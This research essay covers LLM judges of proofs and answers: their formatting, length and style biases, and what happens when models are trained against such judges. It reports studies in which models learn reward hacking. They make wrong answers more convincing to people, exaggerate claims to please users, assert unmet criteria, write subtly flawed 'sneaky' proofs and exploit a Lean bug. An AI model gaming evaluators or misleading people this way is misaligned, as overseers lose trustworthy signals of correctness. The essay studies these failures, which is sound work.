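An AI judge can score well by recognising which model wrote an answer, without checking whether the answer is correct. Suppose that model A answers 80% of questions correctly, model B answers 40% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 48% of the questions, and only B is right on 8%. A judge that recognises A's style and always chooses A will be right in 86% of the cases where only one answer is correct, even though it checks no mathematics and is wrong whenever only B is right.

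In that example, style is evidence of correctness because the better model has a recognisable way of writing. Style is no longer evidence if both answers come from model A. A judge that did well at comparing different models could therefore do badly at picking the best of several attempts by one model. Similarly, Stephan and colleagues found that their judges reliably identified the better model overall but couldn't reliably improve the answers by choosing between them.

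### The same answer with and without formatting

Outside mathematics, researchers have isolated polish more cleanly. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The judges could call a tie, and that was the right verdict. Soumik measured the bias as

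**formatting bias = share of pairs where the judge prefers markdown − share where it prefers plain prose**

A judge with no preference would score 0, and one that always chose markdown would score 1. Soumik measured length bias the same way, using answers that another model had padded to almost three times their original length without adding facts.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
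| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. To see whether the formatting made the answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%. With so few pairs and only two people, 57% could mean a slight preference or none.

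The judges disagreed more about length. Three preferred the padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Soumik also cut some complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges, including the three that preferred padding, chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Preferring the longer answer can therefore be reasonable, since the shorter one may be incomplete.

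Comparing answers with identical content can show that a judge is biased, but not how often the bias leads to a wrong verdict. For a rough estimate, suppose a judge chooses the correct answer 80% of the time when both answers have the same formatting, or odds of 4 to 1. If there were no ties, a bias of 0.76 would mean that the judge chooses markdown 88% of the time when the content is identical, or odds of about 7.3 to 1. Suppose also that correctness and markdown each multiply the odds independently.

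| Formatting | Chance of choosing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Only the correct answer has markdown | 97% |
| Both or neither have it | 80% |
| Only the wrong answer has markdown | 35% |

If correct and incorrect answers each have markdown half the time, the judge is right 73% of the time overall. The bias lowers its accuracy by only seven percentage points, but the judge usually picks the incorrect answer when only that answer has markdown. The bias does not lower accuracy when all answers have the same formatting.

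### Where the preferences come from

Judges may learn these preferences from the people whose choices they are trained on. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a model rewrite answers to 100 questions so that each answer had more of it. In one example about exercise, "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Length, lists and jargon are mostly matters of polish, while a vague answer also says less.

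One study compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A list is much easier to detect than a mistake, so a reward model can match many of the annotators' choices by learning to favour lists.

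Models seem to exaggerate such patterns. In the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The annotators in the training data may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were also more accurate. A reward model that learned to favour the jargon itself would overrate an ordinary answer with jargon added. The next section covers how a model in training can learn to exploit such preferences.

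Finding an imbalance in the data doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the bias, so Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new examples. In these, the answer that people had rejected was rewritten to contain more of one feature. The models' preference for the features fell, so training data can at least change that preference, though the benefits varied, as described below.

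In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these biases inside the judges. They added cues that shouldn't affect a score, such as an academic-style citation, a more scholarly tone or a note that the answer had been carefully revised. They recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each type of cue tended to shift the activations in its own direction.

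Xu and colleagues tested whether these shifts affected the scores. When they added the shift to the activations for an unaltered answer, the judge scored it as if the cue were there. Subtracting the shift from the activations for an altered answer moved the score back towards its original level. Random shifts of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the shifts can bias scores, though the cues may also act in other ways.

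A judge model's activations could also help identify unreliable scores. Xu and colleagues used them to predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a negative cue, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked the answer. Given one answer that lost at least a point and one that didn't, their method ranked the two correctly 82% of the time on three sets of questions it hadn't seen, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. Negative cues generally moved scores more than positive ones. These results concern surface cues, so they don't show how a judge represents the elegance of an argument.

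### Do stronger models and people have the same biases?

Stronger models are better at grading proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about half as many flawed proofs as Llama 4 Maverick, and the density of notation had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's scores. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave graders only the problem and the solution. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4o's marks were 2.6 points too high on average, and o3's were 0.9 points too high.

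Stronger judges didn't show less formatting bias in Soumik's tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more biased than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o was the least biased of the five judges. This may be because stronger models are better at finding errors, which doesn't help when two answers have the same content. Developers have since released much stronger models, so current figures may differ.

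People share some of the biases, but it is unclear how much. Soumik's two annotators had little or no preference for markdown. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger test, people preferred answers with lists about as often as the reward models did, and the reward models disagreed with people in only about 13% of cases. Differences between the answers or the readers may explain the conflict. People preferred flattering answers about 50% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% for the LLM judges.

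A bias that AI judges share with people is harder to detect, because both studies use people's choices as the standard. A judge that liked lists exactly as much as people do would seem calibrated, even if lists made both overlook mistakes. The readers in these experiments were also choosing the answer they preferred, and a clear layout is a good reason to prefer one of two answers that say the same thing. That preference becomes a problem when someone treats it as evidence of correctness.

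### What makes graders more reliable?

Graders mark much more accurately when they are told what a correct solution contains. Ma and colleagues compared graders that saw only the problem and the solution with graders that also had a reference solution, a marking scheme for that problem, or both. The table shows how far the graders' marks were from the experts' on average, in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
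|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped most, and only o3 improved further when it also had a reference solution. Without either, o3 marked poor solutions 1.7 points too high on average, and marked good solutions 0.8 points lower than it did with both. Having both therefore widened the gap between its marks for good and poor solutions, rather than just making it stricter.

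Part of the gain may come from sharing the experts' marking scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks were further from the experts'. The new schemes may have been worse, or the original one may have given o3 information about how those particular experts would divide the points.

General instructions are less effective. Soumik gave judges a rubric with five broad criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and their agreement with people changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without a derivation. The correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the more permissive rubric, so a grader that fully followed the strict one should probably have agreed with them less. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore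 seems to have graded in much the same way under both rubrics.

Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also tried this on 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. These pairs test polish against correctness more directly than the identical pairs do, because one answer really is better. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, while the other four judges gained between 0 and 4 points.

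Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but didn't measure the effect of either. Uniform formatting would remove differences in formatting, but not in jargon or confidence of tone. Telling the judge to ignore formatting may not work, since the judges described in an earlier section favoured answers in the question's language even after researchers told them to ignore the language.

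Repeating the grading helps a little. When o3 had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, its grades were off by an average of 0.98 points with a single run and 0.93 points with the median of five runs. Repetition averages out random differences between runs, but it can't remove a preference they all share.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' further training reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already preferred lists about as much as people did, so training them against lists moved them away from people's preferences. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

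Better grading also makes it easier to choose between solutions. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked them all. A grader limited to "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48 points out of 7, while ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader used a marking scheme, a reference solution and several runs, and its finer scale let it rank proofs that the simpler grader rated equally.

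### How close do newer graders come to experts?

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They introduced errors such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems into official-quality solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with expert marks from 0 to 7. The errors made the solutions less correct but probably left much of their polish intact, so a grader that relied on polish would have had little basis for telling better solutions from worse ones.

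They measured agreement with the experts using quadratic weighted kappa:

**agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

Each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the difference between the marks, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two experts marking independently reached 0.76.

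None of the models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but not the strongest models available by late 2026, which may do better. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between graders don't mean much.

The reference solution and marking scheme helped less here than in Ma and colleagues' tests. They raised agreement by 0.06 on average, and two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them. They also didn't always make graders less generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks were 1.2 to 1.3 points too high with them and 0.4 to 0.6 points too low without them. Some graders may have given too much credit because a solution made by damaging a good one still matches most of the reference solution.

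Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model argue for each mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each argument is. The model gives more of its later ratings to the marks that look most promising or that it has rated least often. Compared with a majority vote over 16 runs using ProofGrader's instructions, this method raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66.

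This method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which exist for olympiad problems but not for most new research. AI reviewers have also been too ready to accept convincing but unsound research papers.

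## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge of elegance?

Training a model to satisfy a judge of elegance can make the elegance of its proofs almost worthless as evidence of correctness, even if more of the proofs are correct. In the invented collection of 1,000 proofs, 600 were correct, and the judge rated 50% of the correct proofs and 25% of the wrong ones elegant. Suppose a developer trains the model to write proofs that this judge rates elegant. Afterwards, 700 proofs in 1,000 are correct, and the judge rates 90% of the correct proofs and 85% of the wrong ones elegant.

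The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. A proof judged elegant now has a 71% chance of being correct, barely above the base rate of 70%. The last column of the table shows the result if training changes the judge's verdicts in the same way but doesn't improve accuracy.

| | Before training | After, accuracy improves | After, accuracy unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 600 | 700 | 600 |
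| Correct and judged elegant | 300 | 630 | 540 |
| Wrong and judged elegant | 100 | 255 | 340 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Chance that an elegant proof is correct | 75% | 71% | 61% |

If accuracy improves, someone who reads every proof is better off, but someone who relies only on the proofs judged elegant is slightly worse off, because 29% of those are now wrong instead of 25%. The developer can't tell from the judge's verdicts whether accuracy improved, because the share of proofs judged elegant rises from 40% to about 88% either way.

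The ratio doesn't have to fall. If the model could satisfy the judge only by finding better arguments, the judge might rate 90% of the correct proofs as elegant and still only 25% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 3.6. The outcome depends on whether the model can more easily learn to write elegant correct proofs or elegant wrong ones.

The experiments below trained models on the nearest substitutes for judgments of elegance: people's approval, an AI grader's marks, how easily a weaker model could check a solution, and the length of a formally verified proof.

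### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary feedback training could make wrong answers more convincing without making right ones more common. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Reward models that imitated people's judgments scored the answers about passages. The programs had to pass two simple tests, which was close to how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

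People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the answers from after training, though the models' accuracy had barely changed.

| Training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Highest possible ratio, before and after |
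|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, 1.5 |
| Questions, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, 1.4 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, 2.1 |

The likelihood ratios in the last column would hold if evaluators had approved every correct answer, so the real ratios were probably lower. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates can't have risen because the model got different questions wrong.

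The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the evaluators' tests, although it never saw those tests in training. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions. Training made the errors in these programs harder to find by making the programs less elegant, so the evaluators' approval is an imperfect measure of elegance.

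The evaluators were misled even though they hadn't supplied the training scores, presumably because they shared weaknesses with the training signal. Holding one judge out of training therefore may not give a developer a reliable measure. Both models were small and are now long out of date, and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or to a referee who spends a week on a proof.

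Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured a similar effect with a method that gives a likelihood ratio directly. A small model, Llama 3 8B, helped shoppers choose among three products. The shoppers saw only the prices, while the model also had information about the products' features. The researchers varied the information the model had about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, and recorded how often the model claimed that it did. They did this before and after training the model for immediate user satisfaction.

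| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the model was 7.4 times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely. If half of the products had the feature, and the model always had that information, its claim would be right 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. Users were more satisfied after training, and more than 80% of responses got the highest rating.

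The training seems to have changed the model's statements to shoppers more than its estimates of whether they were true. Liang and colleagues used separate multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim, and found that its statements depended much less on those probabilities after training. Shopping rewards exaggeration unusually strongly, because customers like to hear that the cheapest product has everything they want. But someone who wants a proof would also be happier with an argument that looks complete than with an admission that a step is missing.

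### When the judge's score and accuracy separate

AI judges used in training can fail even when they are given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems. An LLM judge, given the problem and the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness. In comparison runs, a simple program checked whether the final answer matched the correct one and also gave some credit for using the required format.

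| Training signal | Accuracy, 0.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| LLM judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge, with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The larger model lost nearly all its ability when trained on the judge's score alone. The smaller one ended up more accurate than it began, but its accuracy peaked early in training while the judge's score kept climbing. The runs with the program show that both could have learned much more from the same problems. The researchers saw the model fill its responses with odd formatting that confused the judge.

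The researchers' remedy is gradient regularization. They argue that a model exploiting a judge often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change to the model would make its score drop, so they penalise steep changes in the score during training. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it may not help with elegant wrong proofs. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method could favour a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong, and a judge that overrates a whole style of argument might have such a region.

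The program also had a problem, though a milder one. The smaller model focused too much on formatting, which was the easier part of the score to earn, though neither part was wrong. When regularization reduced this focus, the model's formatting got slightly worse and its accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.2%. A developer who added marks for elegance to marks for correctness could have the same problem if elegance were easier to learn.

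### Which weakness does a model exploit first?

A judge can have a serious weakness that never matters in training, because the model never stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined how often a model produces a flawed kind of answer with how often the judge accepts it. They call the result the flaw's exposure:

**exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × judge's false-positive rate for the flaw**

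A flaw's exposure is the expected number of times that one training step rewards it at the start of training. Suppose each step uses 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 5. A flaw that always fools the judge but appears in only one answer in 10,000 has an exposure of about 0.03, so training would reward it about once every 40 steps.

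Lyu and colleagues tested the formula on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges, using 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes mark as correct. The model hardly ever gave such answers on its own, so the researchers first taught it to give each kind at a rate that didn't depend on how often that kind fooled the judges. They then trained it on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The model learned to exploit a flaw in the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have predicted that flaw in only 6 of these runs, and how often the model already gave each kind of answer would have predicted it in 2.

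They also ran six tests with just two flaws, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors alone predicted different flaws. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure predicted the right flaw every time. Exposure predicts only the first flaw that a model exploits. In some runs, the model later switched to another flaw with a higher false-positive rate, once the judge was already accepting most of the model's empty answers.

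A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers isn't necessarily safer to train against. One judge scored 98% on ordinary answers and another scored 93%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. Some of the empty answers fooled the more accurate judge much more easily.

The model exploited flaws only when it trained on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's score with the others'. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a boost of

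**boost = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)**

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a boost of 2.5; if it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. An empty answer that fools the judge can therefore affect the model more on a hard problem, where it may be the only one accepted, than on an easy problem, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

### What exposure implies for elegant wrong proofs

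Lyu and colleagues studied answers with no mathematics in them, so applying their formula to elegant wrong proofs is an extrapolation. Still, the formula suggests that such proofs would be a more serious problem than strange answers that fool a judge completely. A model trained to write proofs already produces plausible wrong ones, so it doesn't have to discover them during training.

Before training, a tenth of the proofs in the invented collection were elegant but wrong. Suppose a judge of correctness accepts only 20% of these. Their exposure is still 256 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 5 rewards per step. A nonsense answer that the same judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears only once in 10,000 answers, has about 1/200 of that exposure. A developer who looked only for the judge's highest false-positive rate would worry about the nonsense first.

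A judge that rewards elegance alone also rewards every elegant wrong proof. In the original collection, most rewards still go to correct proofs, because 300 of the elegant proofs are correct and only 100 are wrong. On hard problems, where fewer proofs are correct, most rewards can go to wrong ones. In the earlier version of the collection, with only 100 correct proofs, training would reinforce elegant wrong proofs more than four times as often as elegant correct ones, even though the judge's verdict was evidence of correctness when training began.

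An experiment on science questions shows how much a model's starting habits can matter. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared a model for reinforcement learning in two ways. One version learned to copy complete answers from a stronger model, which had seen the marking criteria and been told to maximise its marks. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the stronger model gave to each possible next word. Both versions then trained against the same judge.

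The version that had copied answers increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without doing so. On one question that asked for a physics derivation, it got full marks for describing a complete derivation and calling the answer accurate. The other version gave actual formulas and got 0.648 out of 1. By the end of the comparison, a search for such claims flagged 75% of the first version's answers and 2% of the second's. When Wang and colleagues had the judge mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the version that had copied answers and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the other.

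Both cases used the same judge, so its false-positive rate alone can't explain the difference. The version that copied the stronger model's answers may have learned some self-praise from them, which later training then amplified, as the exposure formula would predict. But the two methods of preparation also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the formula.

### When training on graded proofs works

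Training on an AI grader's marks can also improve proofs. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, a far larger model, and then used reinforcement learning on problems from a set of about 5,000. Each problem had its own marking scheme, which listed the steps that earned points and the mistakes that earned none. Another model marked each proof from 0 to 7.

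| | ProofBench | IMO-ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 20.4% | 55.8% |
| After imitating proofs | 33.3% | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| After training on marks | 44.9% | 40.0% | 67.5% |

Training on marks helped a lot on one set of proof problems and hardly at all on the other. The gain on IMO-AnswerBench is the best evidence that the model's mathematics improved. That benchmark's problems have known final answers, so a more persuasive style wouldn't raise the score. Qu and colleagues also hadn't trained the model on problems that asked only for an answer.

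Gemini 3 Pro, which was not the grader used in training, graded the two proof benchmarks. An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. The reader's marks agreed with Gemini's on most problems, although Gemini's were occasionally a little higher. In one case Gemini gave a much higher mark than the reader did to a proof with an algebraic error and several gaps. One person reading a sample could easily miss a rare problem, but the result is very different from the collapse in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment.

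The marking schemes probably helped, because they tied most of the marks to particular mathematical steps. But Wang and colleagues' judge also had written criteria and still gave marks for empty claims. Detailed criteria are useful only if the grader checks that the proof satisfies them.

This training didn't make the proofs elegant. The evaluator found them well structured and easy to follow, but noted a strong bias toward heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues say that the model, like most language models, tends to calculate instead of finding an elegant structural idea early on. They suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages this.

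They also compared it with Nomos-1, a model about eight times as large that writes more concisely and directly. Nomos-1 scored 28.3% on ProofBench. The evaluator thought its style could "read elegantly" but made hidden mistakes harder to detect. If the evaluator was right, training for concision could lower the likelihood ratio by removing signs of error from wrong proofs without making correct proofs more common.

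### Training for solutions that are easy to check

Rewarding a model only for correctness can create the opposite problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for reaching the known answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on, so their verdicts became weaker evidence of whether it was correct.

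Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Ideally, the verifier would accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, even those written to mislead it. To get closer to this, they gave the large model two roles. In the helpful role they trained it to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role they trained it to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. After each round they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including wrong ones that previous verifiers had accepted.

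The reward for the helpful role combined the verifier's score with the known answer. A correct solution that scored above average earned the difference between its score and the average. A wrong one that scored above average lost that difference, so a more convincing mistake brought a larger penalty. Any solution that scored below average got a fixed penalty.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to check as the starting model's solutions and much more often correct. But they were correct less often than the solutions from the model trained only on correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that the gap might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another rewrote the solution for readers.

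The sneaky solutions show how a model can use the same skill when its answers don't have to be correct. Early ones had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw in otherwise sound reasoning. People seemed to find the later flaws harder to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design problems.

They also tried rewarding the model for the verifier's score alone, whether or not its answer was correct, and ended each round when the model's accuracy fell below 20%. Training new verifiers on the model's latest mistakes generally delayed this collapse, and with some verifiers accuracy never fell below 20% in all 8,000 training steps. Retraining a judge of elegance in the same way might keep it informative for longer. However, the approach still needs someone or something to identify wrong solutions, and it didn't clearly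 make the solutions easier for people to check.

These results all come from easy problems with known answers. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the solver, measured by computing power. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow.

### Shortening verified proofs

Formal verification allows developers to train for brevity without accepting wrong proofs. AI systems that write Lean proofs have usually had no incentive to be brief, because their only reward is for correctness. One Lean proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as its counterpart in ordinary language. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten proofs like this. Its reward was

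**reward = (old length − new length) ÷ old length**

if Lean accepted the new proof and it was no longer than the old one, and zero otherwise. Cutting a proof from 1,000 symbols to 400 earned 0.6. Cutting it to 100 by leaving out a necessary step earned nothing.

Gu and colleagues applied the model repeatedly, starting each time from the shortest proof that Lean had accepted. This shortened proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 57% on PutnamBench, a set of harder, university-level ones. It also shortened four long olympiad proofs by 49%. In an early test, a model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals, and 28% of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast in Lean as the originals.

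Lean rejected many of the model's proposed simplifications. In one test on PutnamBench, it accepted only 1,288 of 4,800 (27%), and on miniF2F it accepted 63%. The model got no reward for the rejected attempts, but a judge that favored brevity and didn't check the proofs would have rewarded many of them. Models also left out necessary steps when users asked them for much shorter solutions.

Length is an incomplete measure of elegance, since a short Lean proof may use a powerful automatic command that hides the main idea. Gu and colleagues say that their method would work with any computable measure of simplicity. An LLM judge's elegance score would be harder to use, because the model might learn to raise the score without improving the style. But if every proof still had to pass Lean's check, the only harm would be ugly proofs with high elegance scores.

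### A check that the author can't influence

The successful experiments mostly checked correctness in a way that the model couldn't influence by writing differently. Tone and formatting don't affect a program that compares two numbers, and a proof step doesn't pass Lean just because it sounds right. The model's writing can still influence an LLM judge that has the correct answer, because the judge also reads the model's text. Ackermann and colleagues gave their judge and their program the same correct answers, but the larger model finished with 1.9% accuracy when trained with the judge and 72.9% when trained with the program.

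Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison, rewarding correct answers instead of a stand-in for people's approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that much of the harm came from the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Independence also depends on how the check works in practice. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) mentions a model that exploited a fault in one version of Lean to get invalid proofs accepted, so developers need to audit formal checks too.

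A reliable check protects the correctness of the proofs, but not necessarily the value of elegance as evidence. Suppose a developer rewards elegance only in proofs that pass the check. The model may still learn to write every proof in the same elegant style, because it often can't tell which of its proofs are wrong. If 900 of its 1,000 proofs are correct, and the judge calls 90% of the correct proofs and 90% of the wrong ones elegant, the likelihood ratio is 1. A proof then has a 90% chance of being correct whether or not the judge calls it elegant.

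But if they give this model harder problems, and only 300 of its next 1,000 proofs are correct while its style stays the same, 630 of the 900 elegant proofs will be wrong. Readers relying on a likelihood ratio of 2 measured before the training would expect an elegant proof to be right 46% of the time, when the true figure would be 30%. To find the new ratio, someone would have to collect judgments of elegance on the trained model's proofs and compare them with the results of a correctness check that was not used in its training.

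## How much weight can a model's taste carry where correctness cannot be checked?

Most research plans and conceptual arguments cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A laboratory that can run only one of two year-long studies will never find out how the other would have gone. An argument about how future AI systems will behave may have no test until those systems exist. People have to rely on judgment in such cases, so a model with good judgment would be especially useful, but it would also be especially hard to tell if a model's judgment was bad.

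Researchers often call this kind of judgment "taste". It is broader than a sense of elegance because it also covers whether a plan is important and practical. Several 2026 studies measured models' taste, but they defined a right answer differently. A model can be good at predicting which plans experts like, or which papers become popular, without being good at predicting which are correct.

### Agreement with experts

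*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' preferences between AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One was to measure whether a model can evade monitoring more easily if it notices side effects such as delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal in total.

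The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 points either way, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing.

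Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Experts rarely agreed before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, which also affects how to interpret the researchers' 77%. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers outside their discussion pair.

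| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion was associated with higher agreement only when researchers were strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix quickly. But the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, and agreement across all confidence levels combined stayed close to chance. For a typical pair of proposals, there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to match.

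Some of the models' errors look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite a warning against this in their rubric. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised models' accuracy by 17 points.

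TASTE uses expert preference as its target, and nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have worked. Earlier research cited in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. Experts initially favoured ideas from models, but the advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out.

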